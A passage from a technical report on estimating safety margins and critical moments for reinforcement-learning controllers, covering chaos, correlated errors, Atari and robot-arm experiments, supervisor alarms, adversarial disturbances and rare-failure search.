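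SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents in the three simplest tasks, which involve moving a point or balancing a pole on a cart. SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all produced positive exponents in the four tasks with walking or running bodies. The table gives the results for Dreamer V3. The maximum possible reward is 1,000. The last column is for a version that Young and Pugeault trained with a penalty on diverging predictions of the future.

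| Task | Total reward | Exponent | Steps for the gap to double | Exponent with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 | 0.033 | 21 | −0.028 |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 | 0.025 | 28 | 0.023 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 | 0.015 | 47 | 0.024 |
| Walker Stand | 973 | 0.169 | 4 | 0.065 |
| Walker Walk | 949 | 0.161 | 4 | 0.141 |
| Walker Run | 646 | 0.135 | 5 | 0.111 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 | 0.034 | 21 | 0.028 |

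The task with the highest exponent, Walker Stand, also had one of the highest rewards. A positive exponent does not imply a fall. The controllers with positive exponents were chaotic, meaning nearby trajectories separate but remain within a limited region, so the gap between them eventually stops growing. For example, two walkers may get out of step and both keep walking.

Reward can still fall. When Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees, the runs diverged after about 50 steps and their total rewards varied significantly. The penalty lowered the exponent in six of the seven tasks, though in Walker Stand it also reduced reward by about 11 points. When the researchers added noise to the controllers' observations, the penalty improved performance in four of six tasks and made little difference in the other two.

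Chaos can bias Grushin and colleagues' estimate of the expected reward drop. In a simulator without randomness, their method compares many disturbed runs with a single undisturbed one. If the system is chaotic, the undisturbed run's reward may depend on tiny details of its starting state. Suppose it earns 900, but undisturbed runs from practically identical states average 850. The estimated drop will then include 50 that the random actions did not cause. Repeating the disturbed runs more times will not remove this error, but averaging the undisturbed reward over small changes in the starting state would.

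With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards lose about 1% of their weight per step, so a gap with an exponent above 0.01 grows faster than the rewards' weight shrinks. All seven of the original Dreamer V3 exponents exceed 0.01, so the discounted effect of an early error can keep growing until the gap reaches its limit.

A Lyapunov exponent describes only very small disturbances. A controller that balances a pole may correct every slight wobble, and so have a negative exponent, yet drop the pole after a hard push. A burst of random actions complements the exponent by testing how the controller responds to larger pushes.

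### Why independent errors can understate the danger

Random actions are an imperfect model of real errors because they tend to cancel out. Suppose a vehicle makes 100 errors, each moving it one unit left or right. If the direction is random each time, the typical displacement is about 10 units, the square root of 100. If a miscalibrated sensor makes every error go the same way, the displacement is 100 units.

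The difference in collision risk is even greater. If there is a wall 30 units to the right, the vehicle with random errors hits it within 100 steps in about 0.3% of runs, while the vehicle with a constant bias to the right always hits it at step 30.

Designers of learning programs ran into the same effect when they used random actions to explore. Many programs add *white noise*, which is drawn afresh at each step, to their actions. *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that has to reach a flag on a hill, where white noise makes exploration very slow. *Red noise* changes slowly, so one action to the left is likely to be followed by another, and *pink noise* is halfway between white and red. The paper reports significantly better results with pink noise than with white across a wide range of simulated tasks.

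López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, measured how far a simulated robot arm moved when driven by noise alone for 100 episodes of 50 steps. The noise at any single step had the same distribution in each condition, and only the correlation between successive steps changed. On average, the gripper's greatest distance from its starting point was 24.5 cm with white noise, 47.0 cm with pink and 61.4 cm with red. López and Cruz recommend moving toward red noise when training robots, because it makes the motion smoother without slowing learning. For a safety analyst, the 2.5-fold increase in reach from white to red noise matters more, and it came entirely from the correlation between steps.

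The average position can hide this difference. Hollenstein and colleagues (2024) found in *Pink Noise LQR* that, in systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, correlation between successive disturbances changes the expected cost but not the expected trajectory. Errors to the left and right balance out in the average position, but both add to the cost. The noise also added the same expected cost from every starting state, so a test that added noise to the controller's actions in such a system would rate all moments as equally critical. The expected reward drop can still differ between moments, because measuring it involves replacing the controller's actions, which also removes the corrections that a state far from the target requires.

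Whether correlation matters depends on how quickly errors fade. The next table gives the typical deviation after 100 steps, assuming that the deviation at each step is r times the previous deviation plus a new error of one unit.

| Factor r | One error, at the first step | 100 errors in random directions | 100 errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 2.3 | 10 |
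| 1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 12,500 | 30,100 | 137,800 |

When r is 0.5, errors die out so quickly that random ones are a reasonable substitute for a bias. When r is 1.1, a single early error is enough to cause disaster, and random errors reveal the danger as well as a bias would. Random errors are most misleading when r is close to 1, as it is for a vehicle that drifts without detecting it. The deviation neither shrinks nor grows rapidly on its own, so its size depends on whether the errors push in the same direction.

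### When a short burst is informative

A short burst of random actions is a good test if the controller either recovers or fails soon afterwards, because the outcome then occurs within the simulation and while the discount still gives it some weight. Errors that grow slowly are harder to detect. At the rate for Cartpole Swingup, a gap of 0.0001 takes about 618 steps to reach 1, well beyond the 459 steps that Grushin and colleagues simulate. A full random action creates a larger initial gap. At the same rate, a gap of 0.1 takes about 155 steps to reach 1, when rewards still have a fifth of their weight.

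The burst also has to be long enough to reach the hazard. When nothing corrects them, random errors take about d² steps to move the vehicle d units, while a constant bias takes only d steps. A burst of 32 random errors typically moves the vehicle 5.7 units, which a biased controller covers in six steps. Matching 30 steps of bias would take about 900 random actions.

Longer bursts of random actions have a different problem, because the controller can't make corrections during them, while a controller with a faulty sensor usually keeps steering, even if badly. If 32 random actions would topple a balancing robot from any position, the drop in reward is large everywhere and can't be used to identify the dangerous moments. The right burst length depends on how long the controller's real mistakes tend to last before something corrects them.

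Finally, the analyst needs to know whether real mistakes are independent. Electrical noise in a sensor may be nearly independent from one reading to the next, but an outdated map or a misread road sign produces the same mistake repeatedly. If there is a trusted reference, such as a human supervisor's corrections, the analyst can compare the controller's actions with it and check whether an error tends to be followed by another in the same direction.

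If it does, one option is to draw a single random action and repeat it for the whole burst. Two steps from the ledge, two independent random actions give a drop in reward of 3.33. If the controller repeats the first action instead, it falls one time in three and the drop in reward is 10. At a tolerance of 5, repeating the action shrinks the safety margin from 2 to 1 when the controller is two steps from the ledge, and from 6 to 2 when it is three steps away.

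## Simulator experiments with random actions

In their own experiments, Grushin and colleagues used only independent random actions, in two Atari games. In Pong, a program moves a paddle and wins or loses one point per rally. In Beamrider, it steers a ship and shoots at enemy ships, which can destroy its ship. For each game, they trained one program with APE-X, which learns Q-values, and one with A3C, which learns a probability for each action.

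The Pong programs played almost perfectly, winning by an average of 20 to 21 points in games to 21. The Beamrider programs scored about 7,000 points per game, which Grushin and colleagues call an intermediate level. *rl experiments*, a page of results for RLlib, the software library they used, lists Beamrider scores from about 1,900 to 4,500 for several programs and about 13,000 for Rainbow, a stronger method. The Beamrider programs therefore still made mistakes of their own, which makes them a useful test of the measure's main weakness.

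### From proxy values to a table of margins

For each program, Grushin and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes and examined one moment in each. In half the episodes, they picked the moment at random. In the other half, they picked the moment whose proxy value was furthest from those already in the sample, because most moments have a low proxy value. At each moment, they measured the expected reward drop for bursts of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 random actions.

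Four programs, 1,000 moments and six burst lengths make 24,000 measurements, each averaged over at least ten disturbed runs. The whole job took about a week on a computer with an eight-core processor and one graphics card. Turning the measurements into a table of safety margins then took only seconds:

1. Discard the 50 moments with the highest proxy values, because data there are sparse and noisy.
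2. For each burst length, plot the other 950 moments on a chart, with the proxy value on the horizontal axis and the measured drop on the vertical axis.
3. Replace each point with a small, smooth hill and add up the hills. This is a *kernel density estimate*, and it fills the gaps between the points.
4. Divide the chart into 200 columns and rescale each one so that its density sums to 1. A column then gives the estimated distribution of drops at one proxy level.
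5. In each column, find the drop that 95% of the distribution lies below. Joined together, these values form the 95th percentile curve.
6. Wherever the curve falls as the proxy rises, raise it to its previous level. This can only make the margins more cautious.
7. For a given proxy value and tolerance, find the longest burst whose curve is within the tolerance, provided that the curves for all the shorter bursts are too.

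For example, suppose that at a proxy value of 3, the curves for the six burst lengths have values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.9. The margin is then 4 at a tolerance of 0.5 and 8 at a tolerance of 1.

For the A3C program in Beamrider, a single random action had little effect unless the proxy value was above 5. The proxy for this program is a difference between log probabilities, so a value of 5 means the program's most likely action is about 150 times as probable as its least likely one. With 16 random actions, the drop in reward was noticeable even at a proxy value of 1.

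The relationship was noisy. For bursts of up to four actions, many moments with the highest proxy values had a drop of about zero. In Pong, the A3C program hardly ever lost a point, but its proxy still underestimated the importance of moments with values between 4 and 8, so good play does not guarantee a good proxy.

### How often the limit held

To check the curves, Grushin and colleagues rebuilt them from 800 of the moments, leaving out the 5% with the highest proxy values, and tested them on the remaining 200. If a curve is accurate, the measured drop at a new moment should be on or below it 95% of the time. Across the 24 combinations of program and burst length, the share of drops on or below the curve ranged from 93% to 100%, and it was under 95% in six combinations.

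A sample of 200 moments has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the 93%. Chance is unlikely to explain the 100%, because if the true rate were 95%, 200 successes out of 200 would occur less than once in 28,000 tests. The curve with the 100% result was probably too high, and therefore too cautious. Grushin and colleagues suspect that the smoothing in step 3 raised it. Each hill is about a third as wide as the overall spread of proxy values, so moments with high proxies, which tend to have large drops, can raise the curve at lower proxy levels.

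The overall rate can be accurate even when there are errors at particular proxy levels. They roughly estimate that the curve at any one level is based on the equivalent of 35 to 51 moments. With 40 moments, the 95th percentile depends mostly on the two or three largest drops. They calculate that the true success rate at a single level could be 8 to 10 percentage points lower than intended, but they consider this too pessimistic for low proxy values, where the sample contains more moments.

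The test moments may also have been very similar to the ones used to produce the curves. Atari games are deterministic, and a program could excel at them by memorizing a sequence of actions, according to the documentation for Gym, a collection of test environments. RLlib's *atari_wrappers.py*, the code that prepares these games for training, varies the start of each game by up to 30 idle actions. A truck encounters far more variety, so the success rate in Atari may not hold for trucks on the road.

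The limit also applies only to the average loss, as in the ledge example. In Pong, losing a point reduces the reward by 1. With a tolerance of 0.5, a moment in the game can therefore have a margin of 8 even if eight random actions lose a point in almost half of all runs.

### When 32 random actions did less damage than 16

The Pong program that sometimes played badly after a burst and lost a second point was trained with APE-X. At some high proxy values, its curve for 32 random actions was even lower than its curve for 8. Grushin and colleagues do not explain why the second loss could be more likely after 16 random actions than after 32. Perhaps the program regained control of the paddle at a different stage of the next rally.

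As a result, the table of margins has no value of 16. A margin of 16 requires that 16 random actions be tolerable and 32 not. If 32 actions do less damage than 16, any tolerance that allows 16 also allows 32, so the margin jumps from 8 to 32.

An operator who reads a margin of 32 will assume that 24 random actions are also tolerable, but the experiment did not test bursts of 24. Grushin and colleagues recommend testing more lengths in such cases, for example every length from 1 to 32, which would require more than five times as many measurements. The problem was minor for the A3C program in Pong and did not occur in Beamrider, where the curves always rose with burst length.

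### Warnings before the loss of a ship

The accuracy of the curves shows how well the proxy predicts lost reward. To test whether it also predicts catastrophic failure, Grushin and colleagues ran 100 episodes for each Beamrider program and looked up the safety margin one, two and four steps before the program lost its ship. They left out Pong because its programs rarely lost a point.

| Program | Tolerance | 1 step before | 2 steps before | 4 steps before | Average over the game |
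|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| A3C | 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 3.09 |
| APE-X | 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| A3C | 1 | 2.48 | 4.00 | 3.42 | 9.20 |

For A3C, the margin was already well below average four steps before the loss. For APE-X, it was about average at that point and fell only in the last two steps.

For the A3C program, the number of episodes with each margin can be inferred from the means and standard deviations, because the table of margins contains only the values 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. At a tolerance of 0.5, the mean margin one step before the loss is 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.50, which fits 53 episodes with a margin of 1 and 47 with a margin of 0. By the same reasoning, the margin was 0 in 18 episodes four steps before the loss and 1 in all 100 episodes two steps before it. An alarm set to sound at a margin of 0 would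 therefore have sounded in 18 episodes four steps before the loss, stopped in all of them by two steps before, and sounded in 47 episodes one step before.

An alarm set to sound at a margin of 1 or less would have been on at all three steps in every episode. Grushin and colleagues do not report how often the margin is that low during the rest of the game, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

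They also reported that the proxy value one step before the loss was among the highest 5% of values in the game for 47% of A3C's losses and 22% of APE-X's. If the proxy were unrelated to the losses, the figure would be about 5% for both programs. They conclude that supervising 5% of A3C's decisions could prevent almost half of its losses.

If a program makes 1,000 decisions for each ship it loses, an alarm on the top 5% of proxy values flags 50 decisions per loss. For A3C, the alarm flags the decision just before the loss 47% of the time, so it flags about 105 other decisions for each one that immediately precedes a loss. For APE-X, it flags about 226 others. Both numbers triple if the program makes 3,000 decisions per ship.

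Flagged decisions probably come in clusters, and an operator would experience each cluster as one alarm. If a cluster lasts ten steps, A3C produces about ten false alarms for each true one and APE-X about 22. Some of the false alarms may still be useful, because they come a few seconds before a loss or at a dangerous moment that the program happens to handle well.

For APE-X, an alarm at a margin of 0 would catch every loss, because the margin was 0 one step before the loss in all 100 episodes. But it would also sound more often, during more than 5% of the game. In 78% of these losses the proxy was outside the top 5%, and since the margin never rises as the proxy rises, all higher proxy values must also have a margin of 0.

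A supervisor would have 67 milliseconds to act one step before the loss and 267 milliseconds four steps before it. These times assume RLlib's default of repeating each action for four frames, as Grushin and colleagues do not report a different setting. Atari games show 60 frames per second, so the program would make 15 decisions per second. People need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on, and a supervisor would also have to understand the situation and choose a better move.

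The A3C warning may start earlier, since its margin was already low at the earliest step in the results. Measurements 15, 30 and 60 steps before the loss would show whether a supervisor has one, two or four seconds of warning. A controller that makes one decision per second would give the supervisor more time for the same number of steps, but its proxy might behave differently.

No human intervened in the experiment, so the claim that supervision could prevent half of the losses is untested. It is also true only if the ship can still be saved when the human intervenes. One step before a collision, every available move may end in a crash. Researchers could check this in the simulator, without human participants, by restoring the game at various points before each loss and searching for a sequence of moves that saves the ship.

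### Whether the proxy makes up for a mistaken policy

Grushin and colleagues respond to the problem of mistaken policies by arguing that the proxy will usually be high even when the expected reward drop is small. They intended the Beamrider experiment to test this argument.

The results partly support this. Margins were low just before the losses, which means the proxy was higher than usual, especially for A3C. But the proxy was not in the top 5% before 53% of A3C's losses and 78% of APE-X's.

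The experiment also tested only half of the argument, because it did not confirm that the expected reward drop was small when the proxy was high. Grushin and colleagues excluded the last 32 steps of each episode when they built the table of margins, and they do not report the expected drop just before the losses. If random actions would have made the losses even worse at some of those moments, the proxy was predicting the drop as intended, and those cases provide no evidence about mistaken policies.

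The exclusion also affects the table. At 15 decisions per second, the 32 excluded steps cover about two seconds, when the program was in the most trouble. The table's margins for moments just before a loss therefore come from earlier moments with similar proxy values, which may have been easier to survive. Discarding the highest 5% of proxy values in the sample also leaves the table without data for the most extreme moments.

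### What a lost ship costs

The tolerances of 0.5 and 1 are hard to interpret without knowing how losing a ship affects the reward. RLlib's code ends the episode without a penalty when the program loses a life, and it leaves the scaling of rewards to another part of the library. Stable-Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*, the documentation for a similar library, describes the usual method, which replaces every reward with −1, 0 or 1 according to its sign. Grushin and colleagues probably used this scale, since a tolerance of 1 would otherwise be negligible next to a score of 7,000.

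If the game does not deduct points for a lost ship, the program loses only the points it would have earned later. Suppose it would have hit one enemy every 20 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, it loses future hits worth 5. If the game continues with a new ship after 40 steps, it loses only about 1.7. If the program hits an enemy only once every 200 steps, it loses 0.5 when the ship is gone for good, so the certain destruction of that ship would be acceptable at a tolerance of 0.5.

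The drop in reward can also be large when the ship is safe. If a burst of random actions makes the program miss two easy targets, the reward falls by up to 2, four times the drop from losing the ship in the last example. In Beamrider, the expected reward drop therefore measures missed points, and it reflects lost ships only to the extent that the program needs ships to earn points. A separate penalty for losing a ship would tie the reward drop more closely to ship losses, but the designers would have to choose the penalty's size.

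### Programs that stop recognizing critical states

The proxy depends on what a program has learned, which further training can change without affecting the program's score. *The Evolution of Criticality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Karpenahalli Ramakrishna, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tracked the variance of the Q-values across actions while programs learned two tasks.

In the first task, the program had to cross a maze through a narrow gap between two cliffs. The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and -1 for entering a cliff. The gap was 0.3 units wide and each move covered 0.5 units, so any move up or down inside the gap took the program into a cliff. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues trained five programs that reduced their random exploration on a fixed schedule and five that adjusted it according to their progress.

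Both groups reached similar rewards after about 1,200 of the 2,000 episodes. The programs on the fixed schedule learned that the gap was critical but later lost this information, while the adaptive programs appeared to retain it. In the paper's example of this loss, the high variance around the gap had faded by episode 1,900.

The second task was simulated highway driving, with five programs of each kind and four hand-built dangerous situations. On the fixed schedule, the variance rose for about 1,000 episodes and then declined in all four situations, while the reward kept improving. With adaptive exploration, the variance declined in only one situation.

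The cause is unclear. Karpenahalli Ramakrishna and colleagues think programs need varied experience of critical states, including the results of wrong actions. Yet in the maze, the programs that lost the knowledge had tried the fatal moves more often than those that kept it, and both groups had passed through the gap about equally often. There were few runs, and the researchers acknowledge that high variance may reflect a program's uncertainty instead of real danger.

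The experiments did not measure the expected reward drop, but it probably would not have shrunk, because the cliffs did not move and a random move inside the gap was as deadly at episode 1,900 as at episode 500. Suppose an analyst builds a table at episode 500 that lists a margin for each proxy value, when the proxy is about 1 at safe moments and 8 in the gap. If the proxy in the gap later falls to 1, the old table gives the gap the same wide margin as open ground.

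A new table would include some large drops at a proxy of 1. If these were common enough, the margin would shrink wherever the proxy was 1, and the operator would get many false alarms in open ground. Analysts therefore need to rebuild the table after each round of training and compare the new proxy values in known dangerous situations with the old ones.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, looked for warning signs in Q-values during a different kind of failure. They trained programs for simulated robots on recorded data, then let them continue learning by trial and error. They use "catastrophic failure" to mean a sharp fall in the success rate early in this second phase, whereas this report uses it to mean an accident.

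Three indicators were tested on four tasks, with three runs each. Two compared the program's current preferences between its new and old actions with its preferences at the end of training. The third measured how quickly the program's Q-values were changing. None reliably matched the collapses, even though the first two used information available only after training. An operator whose controller keeps learning after deployment should therefore not rely on these indicators to detect a decline in its performance, although the result does not rule out that the gap between Q-values predicts accidents.

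### How people respond to critical states

Whether a warning helps also depends on the person who receives it. Grushin and colleagues plan to study human supervisors. In a related 2018 study, Huang and colleagues examined whether people judge a program more accurately after seeing what it does in the states it rates as critical.

In their first experiment, 72 people answered questions about programs that play Pong. Some saw a set of critical positions that the researchers had put together, which was either correct or contained one kind of error. Others learned only that the program won 95% of its games. Participants then rated their trust in the program and decided, for each of six positions, whether they would take control.

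People who saw the program make a wrong move in a critical position trusted it significantly less. When a critical position was missing from the set, implying that the program did not recognize it as critical, their trust ratings did not fall significantly. They were somewhat more inclined to take control in the critical positions, but this could have been due to chance. Even after seeing a correct set, almost half of the participants would have taken over in a critical position that the program could handle.

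The second experiment used two programs that steered a car past slower traffic in a simulator. One had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed about once in 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds, crashed about once in 640 steps and failed in some simple situations. Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps from each program and kept the 10% that were most critical by their measure. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and chose the most critical state from each group.

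Sixty people took part in three groups. One group saw these ten critical states for each program, another watched each program drive for a minute, and the third saw each program's actions in random states. Only the people who saw the critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the worse program. Their trust ratings also tended to favor the better program, but the difference was not statistically significant.

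The people who saw critical states were also more willing to leave either program in control at dangerous moments. This saves effort if the program can cope but is otherwise risky. Both programs still crashed regularly, although some crashes were unavoidable because the programs could only steer.

The experiment supports using critical states to choose between programs before deployment. It provides less support for live alarms, because the participants judged individual situations in a questionnaire and never had to take over a moving car. They also responded only weakly when critical states were missing, which is a particular concern for a program that has stopped recognizing a danger. The dangerous state would disappear from the list of critical states, and a supervisor might not notice.

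## Searching for the worst error and the rare failure

Instead of averaging over random actions, an analyst can look for the error that does the most damage, which gives the worst-case drop.

### Attacks based on the controller's own preferences

Lin and colleagues attacked game-playing programs by altering the input image so that the program would choose its lowest-rated action. They attacked only when the gap in probability between the program's highest-rated and lowest-rated actions was large, converting Q-values to probabilities where necessary. The alterations changed each pixel by less than about 1% of its range.

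In five Atari games, attacking a quarter of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them. Programs trained with DQN, which learns Q-values, were more vulnerable than those trained with A3C in most of the games, but not in Pong. Lin and colleagues did not report what happens if the attacker picks a quarter of the steps at random, or forces random actions at the chosen steps. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of good timing from the effect of a bad action.

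A second attack was meant to lead the program to a particular state. A video-prediction model estimated where different sequences of actions would lead, and the attacker altered the images to make the program follow the sequence that would bring it closest to that state. This worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games for targets up to 40 steps away. But the targets were states that random actions had already reached, so the test doesn't show whether an attacker can find hazards that random actions almost never reach.

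Grushin and colleagues decided against using the policy's lowest-ranked action because the policy is "potentially unaware of its own failings". This objection applies to Lin and colleagues' method, but not to an adversary that tries disturbances and learns from the results.

### A disturbance that learns from failed tasks

In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a second program, called an adversary, to make robot arms fail at tasks they had learned by imitation. The adversary adds a small disturbance to each of the robot's commands, and receives a reward of −1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The researchers call their measure SCRIM.

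Each component of a command ranges from −1 to 1. The adversary could change a component by at most 0.005 when the robot was stacking cubes or turning a faucet, 0.002 when it was inserting a peg, and 0.2 when it was hammering a nail. The score of a state s is

C(s) = the largest value, over permitted disturbances δ, of [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a + δ)]

where a is the action that the expert took in the demonstration and Q is the discounted probability of success. The score is close to 0 if no permitted disturbance matters, and close to 1 if one of them turns an almost certain success into an almost certain failure. It is a worst-case drop for a single step, like the constant u in the theory of imitation learning, but it covers only small errors.

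The limit on size must be high enough for disturbances to have an effect, but low enough that the adversary can't ruin the task at almost any moment, which would make every state look critical. To choose the limit for cube stacking, Ciftci and colleagues added random noise to every command. The robot succeeded in 72% of runs without noise, 42% with noise of up to 0.003, 24% with up to 0.005 and none with up to 0.02.

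The measured score differs from the formula in two ways. First, the adversary may not have found the worst disturbance, in which case the score will usually be too low. Second, the calculation assumes that the adversary keeps disturbing the robot afterward, whereas the expected reward drop assumes that the policy resumes undisturbed. Suppose the adversary can ruin a task with certainty at either step 10 or step 20. If it doesn't act at step 10, it can still ruin the task at step 20, so the score at step 10 is zero, even though a single error there would ruin the task.

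### Practice at the critical moments

To test the score, Ciftci and colleagues trained new imitators more heavily on high-scoring states. They did the same with several other measures and adjusted the weights so that each measure concentrated training to the same degree. The table gives the percentage of successes in 100 runs.

| Basis for the weights | Stack cubes | Turn faucet | Insert peg | Hammer nail | Mean |
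|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all states equal) | 68 | 39 | 26 | 61 | 48.5 |
| Closeness to the object | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Small commands | 41 | 21 | 5 | 69 | 34.0 |
| Variance of Q-values | 77 | 44.6 | 10 | 65 | 49.2 |
| Best minus mean Q-value | 74 | 33 | 10 | 67 | 46.0 |
| SCRIM | 91 | 47 | 25 | 83 | 61.5 |

SCRIM's gains over equal weights in cube stacking and hammering are about four standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to luck in the test runs. The gain with the faucet is only about one standard error, and there was no gain with the peg. Ciftci and colleagues explain that weighting helps only if the original imitator makes larger errors in critical states, as in cube stacking, where its errors tended to grow with the score.

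Huang and colleagues introduced the gap between the best and mean Q-values, which is the measure most similar to the expected reward drop. Its average is below that of equal weights because of the peg task. Over the other three tasks, it averages 58%, compared with 56% for equal weights and 74% for SCRIM.

The comparison probably favors SCRIM slightly, because the paper reports results for several SCRIM settings but no similar search for settings that suit the other measures. The 91% for cube stacking is the best result across those settings. Four degrees of concentration gave 84% to 91%, and five limits on the disturbance gave 73% to 91%. All of these beat the 68% for equal weights. With the faucet, however, one of the five limits gave 37%, slightly worse than equal weights.

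Ciftci and colleagues also proved a bound that helps explain why weighting can work. If ε is the limit on the disturbance and the imitator's errors are small,

expert's return − imitator's return ≤ average of [C(s) × (error in s)²] / [(1 − γ)ε²] + smaller terms

The average is over the states the expert visits. If one state has ten times the score of another, an error of the same size counts ten times as much. The proof assumes that the chance of success changes smoothly with the action and that no nearby action is better than the expert's. Smoothness is doubtful for grasping, where a tiny shift can determine whether the gripper holds the object. The bound also uses an ideal score, so it guarantees nothing about the trained adversary.

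The researchers then tried the method on a real robot arm controlled by a large model that takes images and written instructions as input. The adversary trained on the robot itself, for 50 runs of cube stacking and 150 of hanging a roll of tape on a hook. With SCRIM weights, success rose from 56% to 76% in cube stacking and from 56% to 88% with the tape. Each figure comes from 25 runs. The tape result is much stronger evidence, because if weighting made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 23% for the gap in cube stacking.

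These experiments test whether the score is useful for training, not whether the robot's own failures follow high scores, which is the kind of test the Beamrider experiment ran for safety margins. They also count failed tasks rather than harm, so a hammer that falls on an empty table counts the same as one that falls on someone's hand, and a robot that bumps into a person but finishes the job counts as a success.

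The scores did contain some information that the success rate lacks. Two demonstrations both counted as successes, but the one with a high average score came close to failure, ending with the upper cube barely balanced on the edge of the lower one. The one with a low average score ended with the cube centered.

### Why the measures peak at different moments

During a hammering demonstration, SCRIM peaked just before the robot grasped the hammer, as the gripper lined up with the handle. A small error at that point can cause a poor grip, which makes the robot drop the hammer. The two measures based on Q-values missed this phase and peaked when the robot was touching objects.

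These measures cover the full range of commands, while SCRIM covers only those within a permitted disturbance of the expert's command. Suppose that at one moment 30% of all possible commands ruin the task, but none of them is within the permitted disturbance. At another moment only 2% ruin it, but some of those are within the permitted disturbance. If the expert's command always succeeds, the average drop in the chance of success is 0.3 at the first moment and 0.02 at the second, while the SCRIM score is 0 at the first and 1 at the second.

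The more useful ranking depends on the errors the controller makes. A well-trained imitator usually makes small errors, so the second moment is more dangerous for it. A controller that misreads a scene may issue a completely wrong command, which makes the first moment more dangerous. Random actions include such large errors, but SCRIM leaves them out.

Averaging over all commands also requires accurate Q-values for commands that the policy never gives, and the program has little experience with those. SCRIM requires accurate Q-values only near the policy's own commands, a region that the adversary explores during training.

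### Random noise at the same moments

Ciftci and colleagues also compared learned and random disturbances directly. They disturbed the original policies only at the steps with the highest scores, using either the adversary or random noise within the same limit. As a control, they used the adversary at the same number of randomly chosen steps. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate fell, based on 100 runs per condition.

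| Task | Share of steps disturbed | Adversary, high-scoring steps | Adversary, random steps | Random noise, high-scoring steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cubes | 5% | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Turn faucet | 5% | 13 | 4 | 0 |
| Insert peg | 30% | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Hammer nail | 10% | 20 | 1 | 3 |

The adversary did more damage at high-scoring steps in all four tasks, although only the difference in hammering, taken alone, is too large to attribute easily to chance. Random noise at those steps had almost no effect, so a test that relied on small random errors would have rated them as safe.

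Random noise rarely pushes in the harmful direction for long. A hammering command has four components, and if the harmful disturbance requires a particular sign for each, random noise matches all four signs at about one step in 16. It matches them five steps in a row about once in a million tries, while an adversary can match them at every step.

In cube stacking, noise of up to 0.005 reduced success by 48 points when the researchers applied it at every step, and by 1 point when they applied it only at the 5% of steps with high scores. If all steps contributed equally, 5% of them would account for 2.4 points, so the 1-point loss is no evidence that the high-scoring steps were especially sensitive to noise.

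The experiment shows only that small random errors can fail to reveal a weakness that small deliberate errors do reveal. It does not refute the expected reward drop, because Grushin and colleagues measure it by replacing the whole action with a random one. In cube stacking, a random command could differ from the policy's by 200 times the permitted disturbance or more, which might well ruin the grasp.

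Testing with a learned adversary does not rely on the policy to identify its own failings, but it does depend on how well the adversary has learned. When Ciftci and colleagues used a version from halfway through its training, the loss at high-scoring steps was 23 points in hammering but only 1 to 5 points in the other tasks, no more than the finished adversary caused at random steps. An analyst who used the half-trained version would have concluded that the robot was robust. Random actions need no training, so they remain a useful check.

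Training the adversary also requires making the robot fail repeatedly, which cannot be done with a loaded truck. Ciftci and colleagues therefore trained an adversary entirely in a simulated reconstruction of the cube-stacking task. Its scores peaked in the same phases as those from the real robot, and weighting by them raised success in the simulation from 40% to 66%. They have not yet tested whether this also improves the physical robot's success.

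### Failures that random testing almost never finds

A controller can also fail without any disturbance, and the expected drop in reward does not measure that risk. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied controllers whose failures were too rare for ordinary tests to find.

The researchers used two simulated tasks. In one, a controller drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if the car hit a wall. In the other, called Humanoid, a controller kept a human-like body standing and failed if the head dropped below 0.7 meters. They trained five controllers for each task. The median Humanoid controller failed once in 110,000 episodes, after training for fewer than 300,000 episodes.

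Learning to predict such failures is difficult because there are so few examples. Uesato and colleagues solved this by using records from training, when earlier versions of each controller failed much more often:

1. During training, record each starting condition, the version of the controller and whether it failed.
2. Train a second program on these records to predict the probability of failure from a given start.
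3. Draw 1,000 random starts for driving, or 10,000 for Humanoid, and pick the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Run the finished controller from that start, and repeat with fresh starts until it fails.

The table gives medians for the five controllers.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
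| Reduction in episodes | 198-fold | 3,100-fold |
| Time with random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with guided search | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

The times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for Humanoid. With training included, guided search was 27 times as fast for driving and 61 times as fast for Humanoid. In a real-world test, where each episode is slow and expensive, the reduction in episodes would matter more.

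A simpler method is to retry the starts that caused failures during training. This often worked, but one Humanoid controller had learned to handle all of those starts and still failed from others.

Because the search favors difficult starts, it doesn't show how common failures are in normal use. Uesato and colleagues estimated the failure rate with *importance sampling*, in which they also sampled difficult starts more often but gave each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Suppose 1% of starts are difficult and the controller fails only in 1% of those, so the overall failure rate is one in 10,000. An analyst runs 10,000 episodes, half of them from difficult starts, and sees about 50 failures. Difficult starts are 50 times as common in the test as in normal use, so each failure counts as one-fiftieth, which gives the correct rate of about one failure in 10,000 episodes. With random starts,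 10,000 episodes would include no failures 37% of the time.

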